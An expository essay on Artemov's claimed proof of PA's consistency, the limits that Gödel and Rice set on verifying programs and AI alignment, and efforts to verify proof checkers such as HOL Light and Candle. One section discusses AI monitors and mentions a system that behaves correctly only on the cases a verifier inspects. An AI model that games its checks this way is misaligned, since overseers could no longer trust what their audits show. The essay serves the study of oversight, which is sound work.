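As Heck points out, the same reasoning works for many inconsistent theories. Suppose someone adds to PA the negation of a theorem whose shortest proof in PA takes a thousand pages. The new theory is inconsistent, but a proof of 0 = 1 in it would also take about a thousand pages, because anyone with a shorter proof could easily turn it into a shorter proof of the theorem. The proof of 0 ≠ 1 takes only a line or two, so the new theory is Rosser consistent. PA with 0 = 1 as an extra axiom fails the test, because it proves 0 = 1 in one line. Passing the test shows only that a theory has no very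 short proof of a contradiction. Since people would soon have noticed such a proof in any theory they used, passing is little evidence that the theory is consistent.

### One statement for each derivation

Since 2019 Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, has argued that PA can prove its own consistency. He keeps PA and the ordinary definition of proof but changes the statement of consistency. His latest account, *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026), starts from Hilbert's idea that consistency concerns *derivations*, or formal proofs. Each derivation has an ordinary whole number as its code, so Artemov treats the consistency of PA as an infinite series of statements, C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, where C(n) means "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1".

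The usual sentence Con(PA) is "for every x, C(x)". Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, objects that "every x" covers too much. The axioms of PA are true of the whole numbers, but also of *nonstandard models*, which also contain infinitely large elements. In some of these models, an infinitely large element satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1". This element does not code a proof that anyone could write down, so Artemov thinks it has no bearing on whether PA is consistent. He also notes that PA proves each C(n), so adding them all as axioms gives no new theorems, whereas adding Con(PA) does.

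Proving each C(n) separately would not amount to proving the whole series, since there are infinitely many. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, therefore asks for a *selector proof*, which has two parts:

1. The *selector* is a computable function s that takes any number n and returns a PA proof of C(n).
2. The *verifier* is a single PA proof that, for every x, s(x) is a PA proof of C(x).

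He argues that mathematicians already use selector proofs without naming them. To prove that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, they take any two polynomials, calculate the coefficients of their product, and prove the resulting equation. This gives a different equation for each pair and a general reason the method always works.

The computer scientist Moshe Vardi asked what was wrong with a simple consistency proof for the theory that combines PA, PA₁, PA₂ and so on, carried out within that theory. Any derivation in the theory is already a derivation in some PAₙ. The theory contains the axiom that PAₙ is consistent, so the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. Artemov answered that nothing was wrong with the proof, because it is a selector proof. Gödel's theorem still prevents the theory from proving its own consistency as a single sentence.

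PA has no such list of consistency axioms, so its selector proof uses *partial truth definitions*. No formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences, but for each n there is a formula Trₙ that defines truth for sentences of complexity up to n, roughly the number of times "for all" and "there exists" alternate. For each sentence A within this limit, PA proves "Trₙ(A) if and only if A". Given a derivation D, the selector builds a PA proof as follows:

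1. Find an n large enough to cover every sentence in D.
2. Let A be the sentence that joins all the sentences in D with "and". Prove A, which is easy because D already proves each part.
3. Prove "if A, then Trₙ(A)", and conclude Trₙ(A).
4. Prove that Trₙ does not hold of 0 = 1.
5. Conclude that 0 = 1 is not among the sentences in D.

PA can also prove that this method works for every derivation, which completes the selector proof. Artemov concludes that the *Encyclopædia Britannica* is wrong to state that no consistency proof of a system can be formalised in the system itself. He accepts Gödel's theorem and disputes only this interpretation of it.

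The selector proof does not contradict Gödel's theorem, because more complex derivations require more of PA's induction axioms. *Non-Compact Proofs* (Artemov, 2025) calls a selector proof *compact* if a fixed finite part of PA is enough for all the proofs the selector builds. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) shows that a compact selector proof of consistency would give a PA proof of Con(PA), since PA can prove that each of its finite parts is reliable. Gödel's theorem therefore rules out compact selector proofs of PA's consistency, but Artemov's proof is not compact.

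### From "PA proves it" to "it is true"

The verifier shows that, for every derivation, PA proves that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. Consistency is the claim that no derivation ends in 0 = 1. Deriving consistency from what the verifier shows requires the reflection principle, which PA cannot prove in general.

Artemov's answer depends on the difference between knowing that a proof exists and having one. For any particular number m and sentence A, PA does prove "if m codes a proof of A, then A". Either m codes a proof of A, in which case PA proves A, or it does not, and PA can confirm this by calculation. Gödel noticed this in 1938. So running the selector on any particular derivation gives a PA proof that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1.

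But a reader can learn this about a particular derivation without a selector, by reading its last line. A participant in *Forward*, a 2019 mailing-list discussion of Artemov's proposal, made the similar point that a very weak theory already proves every statement in the series, and that Artemov's contribution is to show that PA can produce the proofs uniformly. PA cannot get from these proofs to the truth of C(x) for all derivations at once. If it could prove "for every x, if s(x) codes a proof of C(x), then C(x)", it could combine this with the verifier to prove Con(PA).

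Adding a rule that permits this step would produce a stronger theory than PA. Artemov sees a similar pattern in Bryan Ford's 2026 work on *grounded arithmetic*, whose logic does not require every sentence to be true or false. By Artemov's account, Ford derives a single sentence expressing consistency by adding an inference rule that strictly strengthens the original system. The proof can therefore persuade only people who already accept the added rule.

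Whether the last step is needed for a proof of consistency depends on what Con(PA) means. Heck (2019), in *Forward*, asked how anyone could understand Con(PA) except by its standard interpretation, in which the variables refer to whole numbers and the sentence means exactly that no whole number codes a proof of 0 = 1. Goldbach's conjecture is also a "for every" statement whose formal version covers infinitely large elements in nonstandard models, yet nobody concludes that the formal version is stronger than the conjecture itself.

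Artemov's own argument also makes it hard to separate consistency from Con(PA). He sets out to show that PA proves that "PA is consistent" is equivalent to the series of statements. In the formal version of this proof, he translates "PA is consistent" as Con(PA). So PA proves that Con(PA) is equivalent to the truth of every statement in the series, which does not suggest that consistency is weaker than Con(PA). Artemov regards formalisation as a way to check that an informal argument uses no assumptions beyond PA, but even then the formal sentence has to represent the informal one correctly.

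Chow (2019), in *Forward*, doubted that the proposal offered a new philosophical insight. He noted that logicians had long known similar results, including proofs in PA that arbitrarily large parts of PA are consistent. Artemov did add a proof, within PA, that a single method produces all of these proofs.

### Would an inconsistent theory also pass?

Heck's post defined a theory T as "Artemov consistent" if, for every n, T proves that n does not code a T-proof of 0 = 1. Heck then showed that a small part of PA can prove this about every theory that contains basic arithmetic, even PA with 0 = 1 as an extra axiom. The argument takes any number n and considers two cases:

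- If T is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, including the sentence that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1.
- If T is consistent, n does not code a proof of 0 = 1, and T can confirm this by calculation.

Artemov replied that this was a misunderstanding, since his paper had discussed the notion only to compare it unfavourably with his own. Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, answered that Artemov's proof for his own notion was just an informal proof of the notion he had rejected.

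Artemov's definition is stricter in that it requires an explicit selector, but Heck's argument easily yields one, and Artemov gives the construction himself. The selector first checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If it does not, the selector returns the calculation that shows this. If it does, the selector uses the contradiction to prove that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. A ledger program built this way would pass every faulty entry and give the fault as its reason. Grobner shows that this selector works for any theory that contains elementary arithmetic and whose axioms an algorithm can recognise, whether or not the theory is consistent.

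Artemov rejects this selector as a trick. He requires a meaningful informal proof of consistency behind the formal one, and argues that his partial truth definitions provide it. He adds that Gödel's side needs informal judgment too, since someone must decide that Con(PA) expresses consistency and that Rosser's version does not. This is a fair point, but one can understand what Con(PA) means without believing that PA is consistent. Accepting the informal proof behind Artemov's selector, however, requires accepting PA's axioms, because the proof uses them to show that every line of a derivation is true, so a person who doubts PA has no reason to accept the proof.

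The selector that uses partial truth definitions does not detect an inconsistent theory either. Artemov extends his proof to every theory in the language of arithmetic that contains PA, sound or not. Suppose that T is PA with the extra axiom 0 = 1, and that D is the derivation whose only line is that axiom. The selector builds a proof in T that derives 0 = 1 from the axiom, and from this that Trₙ holds of 0 = 1. The proof then shows that Trₙ does not hold of 0 = 1. From this contradiction it can derive that 0 = 1 is not in D, which is false even though the proof is valid in T.

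Adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a theory that is consistent but unsound. By the same method, this theory has a selector proof of its own consistency, although it also proves that it is inconsistent.

Artemov acknowledges that the value of such a proof depends on how much one trusts the theory. He sees an advantage in not having to trust anything beyond the theory, whereas proving PA consistent in PA₁, and PA₁ in PA₂, requires a new assumption each time. In 2026 he added that an inconsistent theory would have no sound informal proof of its consistency. That is true, but someone unsure whether a theory is consistent is also unsure whether the informal proof is sound.

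Grobner proposes a stricter selector, which extracts the finite set of axioms that a derivation uses and relies on a proof in T that those axioms are consistent. For PA, this rules out the trick of deriving the answer from the supposed contradiction. But an inconsistent theory proves everything, including that every finite set of its axioms is consistent.

Gadsby's general explanation is that a theory T has a selector proof that a theory W is consistent exactly when a weak base theory proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". Suppose the base theory proves this implication, and take any number n. If n does not code a contradiction in W, T can confirm that by calculation. If n does code one, W is inconsistent, so T is inconsistent too and proves whatever the selector needs. Conversely, suppose there is a selector proof and n codes a contradiction in W. T can prove by calculation that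 n codes a contradiction, but the selector also gives a T-proof that it does not, so T is inconsistent.

When W is T, the condition is "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", which is trivially true. So every theory that meets Gadsby's basic requirements for T has a selector proof of its own consistency, and the constructions by Artemov and Grobner give inconsistent theories one too. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and looking for such a proof is a no-lose investigation. Gadsby takes no side on whether Artemov's proof establishes consistency, but notes that the selectors from the general result are the kind Artemov rejects.

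The same problem affects a practical use Artemov proposes. Suppose PA proves that every number has some property one can check by calculation. If a number n lacked the property, PA could prove that too and would be inconsistent, so anyone who knows that PA is consistent can rely on the theorem. Artemov thinks the selector proof provides this knowledge and makes PA a "self-certified verification engine" for such theorems. But PA with the extra axiom 0 = 1, which proves the false theorem that every number is even, would have the same certificate.

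### When the other theory is stronger

Selector proofs are more informative when one theory proves the consistency of another, because such proofs don't always exist. In February 2019 Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire each pointed out to Artemov that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA₁, a theory that contains PA and has the consistency of PA as an axiom. By Gadsby's result, such a proof would require PA to prove "if PA is consistent, then PA₁ is consistent". PA₁ would then prove its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's theorem if PA₁ is consistent. By the same argument, PA has no selector proof of the consistency of any theory that contains PA₁.

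PA has selector proofs of consistency for some theories slightly stronger than itself. One such theory adds to PA a weakened consistency statement called slow consistency. Anton Freund and Fedor Pakhomov used a selector to show that if PA is consistent, so is a theory of this kind. Someone who already trusts PA can therefore trust the stronger theory too, which was not obvious beforehand. This falls far short of Hilbert's plan, and Artemov concedes that proving the consistency of ZF, the standard set theory without the axiom of choice, within PA remains out of reach.

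## Do these theorems limit software, institutions and AI models?

Gödel's and Löb's theorems are about formal theories, and few of the things people audit are formal theories. But in 1936 Alan Turing used an argument like Gödel's to show that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Recent papers apply this result to AI systems that check programs and to programs that check AI systems.

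### A program that runs its own verifier

A program *halts* if it eventually stops. Suppose that a verifier, A, reads a program's code and always ends by printing "halts", "does not halt" or "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider a program, here called D, that works roughly as follows:

1. D runs A on D's own code.
2. If A prints "halts", D enters an endless loop.
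3. If A prints anything else, D stops.

If A prints "halts", D runs forever, so A is wrong. If A prints "does not halt", D stops, so A is also wrong. A verifier that makes no mistakes must therefore print "don't know", and D then stops. A verifier that could not abstain would either get D wrong or never finish, which is Turing's result.

Panigrahy and Sharan call a system *accurate* if it is correct whenever it doesn't abstain. People *trust* a system if they assume it is accurate, for good reasons or bad. A system has *human-level reasoning* if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that an accurate system that people trust cannot have human-level reasoning. The program D halts unless the system A prints "halts" for it. Anyone who trusts A can conclude that A does not print "halts" for D, since that answer would be wrong,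 and therefore that D halts, but A cannot give this answer without making it false.

This argument assumes that A is accurate. If A is faulty and prints "halts" for D, then D runs forever, and the people who trusted A have reached a false conclusion. Raatikainen makes the same point about Gödel sentences in *On the Philosophical Relevance of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, where he says there is exactly as much reason to believe a theory's Gödel sentence as to believe that the theory is consistent. In 1940 W. V. Quine ended a book with a proof of Gödel's theorem for his own logical system. Rosser later showed that the system was inconsistent, so its Gödel sentence was false.

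The result also doesn't show that people reason better than machines. A second verifier could report that D halts, and someone who doesn't trust A could run D and watch it stop. The same construction works on people. If a program asks Ann whether it will halt, and loops forever if she says yes, she cannot truthfully say yes, though her colleagues may see that it will halt. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem that human minds surpass every machine. A common objection, which Panigrahy and Sharan mention, is that humans cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound either.

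The problem remains even when the requirements are relaxed. For any time limit, there is a program that will not stop within the limit, and anyone who trusts A can easily prove this, but A must abstain unless it runs for nearly that long itself. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a verifier that gives probabilities and only has to come within 0.25 of the truth. It must still abstain on some program that halts with a probability of at least 0.99. They stress that these are worst cases, and that a system with such gaps could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

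### What Rice's theorem rules out

Auditors rarely want to know whether a program halts, but in 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to every *semantic* property, meaning one that depends on what a program does and not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

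Soundness is a property of this kind. Suppose someone had a procedure that could always tell whether a ledger checker was sound. It would also tell them whether any program X halts:

1. They write a checker that first runs X and then, if X stops, accepts whatever ledger it was given.
2. If X never stops, this checker never accepts anything, so it is sound.
3. If X stops, the checker accepts every ledger, including bad ones, so it is unsound.
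4. The procedure's verdict on the checker therefore settles whether X halts, which by Turing's result no procedure can always do.

Rice's theorem thus rules out a single procedure that is always right, always gives an answer and covers all programs. It allows procedures that give up any one of these, and it doesn't prevent anyone from verifying a particular program. For example, a ledger program might contain this rule:

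accept the payment if amount < 10,000 or approvals ≥ 2

If the rule accepts a payment of $10,000 or more, the first condition is false, so the second must be true. This short argument covers infinitely many possible payments and proves that the rule never accepts a large one with fewer than two approvals.

A verifier can even be right about its own code. Suppose the only loops in a simple programming language are "repeat" loops, which fix their number of rounds before they start, and "while" loops, which continue for as long as some condition holds. A program with no "while" loops always halts. Let V be a verifier that scans a program's text, ignoring anything in quotation marks, and prints "halts" if it finds no "while" and "don't know" otherwise. V can be written with only "repeat" loops, so it correctly prints "halts" for its own code. A program that loops forever when V prints "halts"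 for it needs a "while" loop, so V prints "don't know".

The argument about "repeat" loops, which a person can check, is a good reason to believe that V halts. V's verdict on itself is still not a good reason, because a program that printed "halts" for everything would give the same verdict. Programmers have used arguments of the same general kind as the one about loops to verify much larger programs, including proof checkers.

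### Is AI alignment unverifiable?

An AI system is *aligned* if it behaves as people intend. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. But they point out that developers could build provably aligned systems from operations already proved to be aligned. They conclude that alignment should come from a system's design instead of being imposed on an arbitrary model afterwards.

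Several papers from 2026 reach more pessimistic conclusions. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no verifier can certify every aligned system, certify no misaligned system, and run in a reasonable time, though it can do any two of these. Part of the argument uses Rice's theorem, which Agarwal acknowledges does not strictly apply to deployed language models because they have a fixed maximum input length and finite numerical precision. In principle, one could test such a model on every input. But with 100,000 possible tokens (pieces of words), there are 10^5,000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, which is far too many to test in practice.

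For these models the obstacle is computing time. Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is *NP-complete*, so no method can settle every case in a reasonable time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2026) proves a similar result for an AI system that checks its own understanding of ambiguous instructions. Results like these concern the hardest cases. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses them to argue against general guarantees but accepts that particular restricted systems may be easy to verify.

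The other part of Agarwal's argument is about testing. Suppose a system has a single setting, θ, and outputs 1 for inputs above θ and 0 for the rest. It is aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 give the same results for θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06, so a verifier that must never certify a misaligned system has to reject both. This applies only to a verifier with access to nothing but outputs, whereas Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, so it could read θ. Similarly, tests can easily miss the ledger program's faulty comparison, but anyone who reads the code can find it. Large neural networks also contain the relevant information, though they are much harder to read.

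Agarwal also trained a small network to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square of inputs. A fast verification method certified this for 49% of the square but not for 64% or more. This mainly shows the limits of the fast method, because slower methods can fully settle such questions for networks of moderate size.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, measures the complexity of a case by the length of the shortest program that prints it. He proves that if a theory is sound and a computer can list its proofs, then for any large enough n it proves no statement of the form "this case complies with the policy, and its complexity is above n". He concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity. This doesn't follow, because the theory may be able to prove that a case complies and unable to prove only that its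 complexity is above n. For example, if the policy is that debits must equal credits, a program can check any ledger by adding up its entries, however irregular they are. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each case, but if his conclusion were right, some compliant cases would have no proof that the verifier could accept.

### Must every verifier have another verifier?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that using one AI to supervise another leads to an endless regress:

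1. A general AI can rewrite its own code. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every such system whether it will still be safe after its next change.
2. A supervisor that sees only part of the AI's behaviour can miss a violation, so an adequate supervisor must be as powerful as the AI.
3. The supervisor is therefore a general AI that can rewrite itself, and needs a supervisor of its own, and so on.

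The theorem assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself, but supervisors don't have to. A fixed, fairly short program can check a proof that an action is safe by confirming that each line follows from earlier ones, without predicting what the AI will do. The AI does the hard work of finding the proof. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this arrangement, called *proof-carrying code*, and notes that it prevents the AI from taking safe actions whose proofs are too complex. Somebody still has to trust the proof checker, but Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one can in principle verify a fixed, finite system.

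The paper also concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. But a ledger program could rewrite its search routine every night and always apply the same approval rule, which the rewriting cannot touch. Its behaviour may keep changing, but an auditor can prove once that it will never accept a large payment with fewer than two approvals. Gumbau Mezquita allows that restricting the changes a system can make may avoid the theorem, though the system would lose some of its ability to improve itself.

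The paper also proves that, for every verifier that inspects finitely many cases, some system behaves correctly in those cases and wrongly in all others. But whoever builds that system has to know in advance which cases the verifier will inspect. If an auditor picks 500 of the year's payments at random after the year has ended, nobody can know beforehand which payments will be checked. If 1% of the payments broke the rules, the chance that the sample would include none of them is about 0.99^500, or 0.7%.

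These impossibility results mostly depend on some combination of three demands: the verdict must cover unlimited inputs, one procedure must handle every system, and the procedure must never be wrong. Ordinary financial audits make none of these demands. They cover one organisation's finite records and accept some risk of error. An app store has to judge any program a developer submits, which is close to the second demand, but it can reject programs it can't understand. A guarantee that an AI model will behave safely on every input, and after every future change to its code, comes closest to making all three demands.

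*The Alignment Trap* (2025) contends that the impossibility results hold even if one allows a small margin of error, but that depends on the kind of error. Panigrahy and Sharan's verifier had to be roughly right about every program on which it did not abstain, and this margin did not help. A verifier that may be completely wrong about a small share of cases has a much easier task. According to Agarwal, all current alignment evaluations give statistical assurance of this weaker kind.

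### Gödel's theorem outside logic

The logician Torkel Franzén wrote a book about uses of Gödel's theorem like the common claim that an audit office or a neural network cannot certify itself "by Gödel". *Response / critical review of Franzen's Gödel book* (Koskensilta, 2012) quotes its introduction, which repeats the physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont's description of the theorem as "an inexhaustible source of intellectual abuses". But Franzén was more interested in the mistakes that sensible people make when they think about the theorem. One of his cruder examples, which Zach mentions in a review, is the claim that the Bible must be either inconsistent or incomplete. The theorem does not apply to the Bible, because the Bible is not a formal system of arithmetic. A review by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) makes a similar objection to legal uses of the theorem.

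In the draft *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, Buono (2026) extends a Gödel-type limit to AI systems, legal systems and economic models. Buono argues that none of them can derive a statement of its own limits, because its rules act on terms and not on the rules themselves. But Gödel's coding lets a theory prove statements about its own rules. For example, Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove that if PA is consistent, then PA cannot prove its own consistency.

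An audit office has no list of axioms and rules of inference that determines what it may conclude. Its staff can visit a warehouse, telephone a bank or change their minds, so no formula expresses "the office can prove A". Most rule books contain too little arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply, even if we treat them as theories. Anyone can show that a firm's payment rules are consistent by producing one ledger that satisfies them all, but this is not very useful, because consistent rules can still let one clerk approve the same invoice twice.

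A neural network is a set of numbers and a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* explains that a large language model is not a formal theory, and its "consistency" has no precise definition. A classical theory that contains a contradiction proves every statement, but a model can contradict itself about a date without also asserting that 0 = 1. A model can also print "I am consistent" without proving it.

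Gödel's theorem can still serve as an analogy for the idea that every check relies on something it doesn't establish, though Chow thought this obvious without the theorem. A better reason to discount an audit office's good opinion of itself is that a bad office would probably have the same opinion, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. This reason doesn't require the office to contain any arithmetic, and it allows some self-assessments to be better than others. For example, if an office has different staff redo a sample of its old audits without seeing the original conclusions, the results are better evidence than its director's opinion, but Gödel's theorem provides no basis for distinguishing the two.

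### The best case for a wider reading

Zach thinks Franzén sometimes dismissed respectable arguments too quickly. The physicists Freeman Dyson and Stephen Hawking claimed that Gödel's theorem rules out a complete theory of physics. Franzén replied that the theorem concerns only the arithmetic in such a theory. Zach agrees, but thinks philosophers can apply the theorem usefully once they say precisely what a complete physical theory would be.

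Suppose an AI model marks some sentences of arithmetic as true. A computer could list every sentence the model would ever mark by running it on all possible inputs. If adding these sentences to PA as axioms gives a consistent theory, then by Gödel's theorem that theory cannot prove its own consistency. The model therefore never marks the sentence expressing this consistency as true, although it is true. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about generative models, provided that a sufficiently expressive formal theory represents their reasoning.

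This limit is real but narrow. It applies only if the marked sentences are consistent with each other and with PA, which they would not be if the model ever marked a wrong sum as true. A consistent model must leave unmarked one technical sentence about everything it would ever mark, but it can still correctly check a particular answer or find a bug in its own code.

The popular claim comes closest to being true for a program that searches for proofs in a theory T. If T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, the program will never find a proof in T that T is consistent. But whether the program works also depends on whether its code follows the rules of T. That is a question about one particular program, and the answer may well be provable in T.

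## Can a proof checker be verified with its own logic?

A program that checks proofs in a theory can have faulty code even if the theory itself has no flaws. Programmers have proved that all or nearly all of the code in several such programs is correct. Some of these proofs used the program's own logic, and in some cases the program itself checked the proof.

### Why only the kernel has to be trusted

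A *proof assistant* is a program for writing definitions and proofs in a formal language, with the computer checking each step. Examples are HOL Light, Isabelle, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq). These programs are large because they include search procedures that fill in steps users would otherwise have to write out. Users don't have to trust these procedures. As *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains, a small, carefully written part called the *kernel* checks every proof against the axioms and rules of the logic. If faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it.

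It doesn't matter who or what wrote a proof if a kernel checks it. In *HOL in HOL*, Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) used the AI model Claude to draft proofs for Isabelle. Readers don't need to trust Claude on these proofs, because Isabelle's kernel replayed every one. Claude also helped compare the paper's English statements with the formal ones. No kernel can check that comparison, so readers still have to make it themselves.

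HOL Light's kernel is only about 400 lines of OCaml code. Theorems in HOL Light are a special type of object that only the kernel can create. Harrison compares this restriction to the privileges of an operating system's kernel in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*. One of the kernel's ten basic rules is a function that takes the theorems s = t and t = u and returns the theorem s = u. It fails if the middle terms don't match. Some other proof assistants write out the whole proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check it.

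Even a small kernel can be wrong. Early versions of HOL, an ancestor of HOL Light, had an unsound rule for definitions, and some versions failed to rename variables when they should have. Lean's release notes from 2026 still list fixes for soundness bugs in its kernel.

### The code and the logic

Verifying a proof checker involves two claims, and either can be true without the other. The claim about the code is that the kernel accepts only what follows from the axioms by the rules. The claim about the logic is that the axioms and rules never lead to a contradiction.

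Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies only to the claim about the logic. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (Paulson, 2021) states it as a fact about a theory L and its consistency sentence, Con(L). Con(L) is about what follows from L's axioms and does not mention any program that checks proofs in L.

Harrison puts it more broadly, writing that a logic cannot prove its own consistency "in any way at all", and that proving "the consistency of a proof checker" therefore requires a stronger logic, however the checker is implemented. The first claim has exceptions, including theories like Willard's, which contain less arithmetic, and unusual definitions of consistency like Rosser's. The second phrase conflates the checker's code with its logic, although Harrison elsewhere lists verifying them as separate goals. A reader might conclude that a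 checker's code cannot be verified in its own logic, but that does not follow.

Suppose a theory T could prove that its checker accepts every correct proof and never accepts a proof of 0 = 1. T would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out if T is consistent. But T may well be able to prove that everything the checker accepts has a proof in T. This claim is about a particular program and the derivations it accepts, and it would still be true if T were inconsistent.

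The proof still can't be trusted more than T, because an inconsistent theory would prove the code correct even if it were wrong. Verifying a kernel in its own logic is therefore useful to people who trust the logic but are unsure about the program, as most users of proof assistants are.

### HOL Light inside HOL Light

In 2006 Harrison set out to verify HOL Light's code and logic together. Its logic is a form of *higher-order logic* (HOL), in which "for all" can range over functions and sets as well as over individual things. His proof has five steps:

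1. Translate the kernel's OCaml functions into mathematical definitions in HOL Light.
2. Use these definitions to state the ten rules, and call a formula provable if the rules lead to it.
3. Assign a set to each type of object, and use the sets to define when a formula is true.
4. Prove that each rule leads only from true formulas to true formulas.
5. Conclude that every provable formula is true. Some formula is false, so it is not provable, and the logic is consistent.

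Most of the practical risk was in renaming variables. In HOL, two variables with the same name but different types are different variables. For example, a function might take a truth value x and return another variable, also called x, of an unspecified type α. Replacing α with the type of truth values makes the two variables the same, so a function that ignored its input now returns it. To prevent this, the kernel tries the replacement, raises an error if variables clash, renames one and tries again. Harrison proved that this procedure gives the right result, and step 4 should have failed if it didn't.

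Gödel's theorem matters in step 3, which requires sets large enough for every type. HOL has a type of truth values, which needs a set with two members, and a type of individuals. Every other type consists of functions between simpler types. If there is only one individual, all of these types are finite. For example, there are 4 functions from truth values to truth values, and 2⁴ = 16 functions from those to truth values. All these finite sets fit inside the whole numbers, so HOL Light can construct them.

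But HOL also has an *axiom of infinity*, under which there are infinitely many individuals. This gives much larger sets: the set of whole numbers, the set of all sets of whole numbers, the set of all sets of those, and so on. HOL has a type for each of these, but it can't prove that any single type is large enough to contain them all. Each type is built in finitely many steps, so later sets in the sequence are larger than it.

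Harrison therefore used full HOL to prove that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent, and HOL with an extra axiom, called I, to prove that full HOL is consistent. Axiom I provides a set that has more members than there are whole numbers, and more members than any smaller set has subsets. Ordinary set theory proves that such sets exist, so few mathematicians would object to the axiom. In both cases the proving system is stronger than the one it proves consistent, as in the sequence of theories PA, PA₁, PA₂ and so on.

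The result without the axiom of infinity is still good evidence about the code. According to Harrison, almost all implementation bugs in HOL systems have involved renaming, and they lead to a contradiction with or without the axiom. Removing the axiom gets around Gödel's theorem but leaves in place the code that people were worried about.

The trusted base is still large. Harrison did not model the rules that let users define new constants and types. He translated the OCaml code by hand, and his translation leaves out some features of the language. For instance, OCaml let programs change a string after creating it, so a program could change the names inside a finished theorem. The compiler, the operating system, the hardware and the copy of HOL Light that checked the proof also have to work correctly.

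### Where the stronger axiom becomes necessary

In November 2026 Benzmüller and Kirchner located the boundary between Harrison's two results more exactly. They studied a simplified higher-order logic inside Isabelle/HOL, which is Isabelle's own version of higher-order logic. When the simplified logic has no axiom of infinity, plain Isabelle/HOL proves it consistent, using a model with a single individual.

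Whether requiring infinitely many individuals causes the difficulty depends on how the requirement is stated. One way is to add infinitely many sentences: "there are at least 2 individuals", "there are at least 3", and so on. Any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these sentences. If the largest number in them is 50, a model with 50 individuals makes them all true, so they cannot lead to a contradiction. Plain Isabelle/HOL can therefore prove the whole list consistent without constructing an infinite model.

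The other way is a single axiom, due to Richard Dedekind. It says that some function sends different individuals to different individuals, but there is at least one individual it never gives. Adding 1 is such a function on the whole numbers, because it never gives 0. No finite model satisfies the axiom, because a function that sends different members of a finite collection to different members of the same collection must reach all of them. The axiom implies every sentence on the list but does not follow from the list. Benzmüller and Kirchner constructed a model with infinitely many individuals in which the axiom fails because the model doesn't contain the function the axiom requires.

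Adding Dedekind's axiom and the *axiom of choice* lets the logic reproduce the core of Isabelle/HOL. The axiom of choice here says that if every object is related to something, some function picks one such thing for each object. If plain Isabelle/HOL could prove the extended logic consistent, it would be proving its own core consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Benzmüller and Kirchner give this argument informally and have not formalized it in Isabelle. They did prove the extended logic consistent after adding a universe of sets to Isabelle/HOL. The sets they needed can all be found by starting from the whole numbers and taking all subsets finitely many times, so the proof uses a small part of ordinary set theory.

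Unlike Harrison's proof, this work is only about the logic. It leaves Isabelle's kernel in the trusted base, along with set theory for the stronger result, and it doesn't cover Isabelle's rules for definitions.

### Candle

Others have filled the gaps in Harrison's treatment of the code. Kumar and three colleagues proved that HOL, including its rules for defining new types and constants, is sound, and produced a verified implementation of its rules. The work led to Candle (2022), a version of HOL Light whose developers proved that every theorem it exports is true in the standard meaning of higher-order logic. Their proof covers the machine code that the processor runs, so users don't have to trust the programming language or its compiler.

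Candle's developers carried out the proof in HOL4, another proof assistant with nearly the same logic. Candle is therefore verified in its own logic but does not check itself, because the verdict depends on HOL4 working properly and not on Candle. The trusted base consists of HOL4, the hardware, the mathematical description of the processor, and an assumption that a large enough universe of sets exists. By Gödel's theorem, some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) reduced the assumption in the earlier soundness proof to a standard assumption of set theory about very large infinite numbers. They also obtained a reflection principle for HOL under the same assumption.

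### Milawa

Jared Davis's 2009 dissertation, *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, describes Milawa, a system with eleven proof checkers of increasing power. Level 1 accepts only the most primitive steps and is simple enough that people can convince themselves it is correct by reading it. Higher levels accept larger steps, which makes proofs shorter and quicker to check, but their code is too complicated to trust just from reading it.

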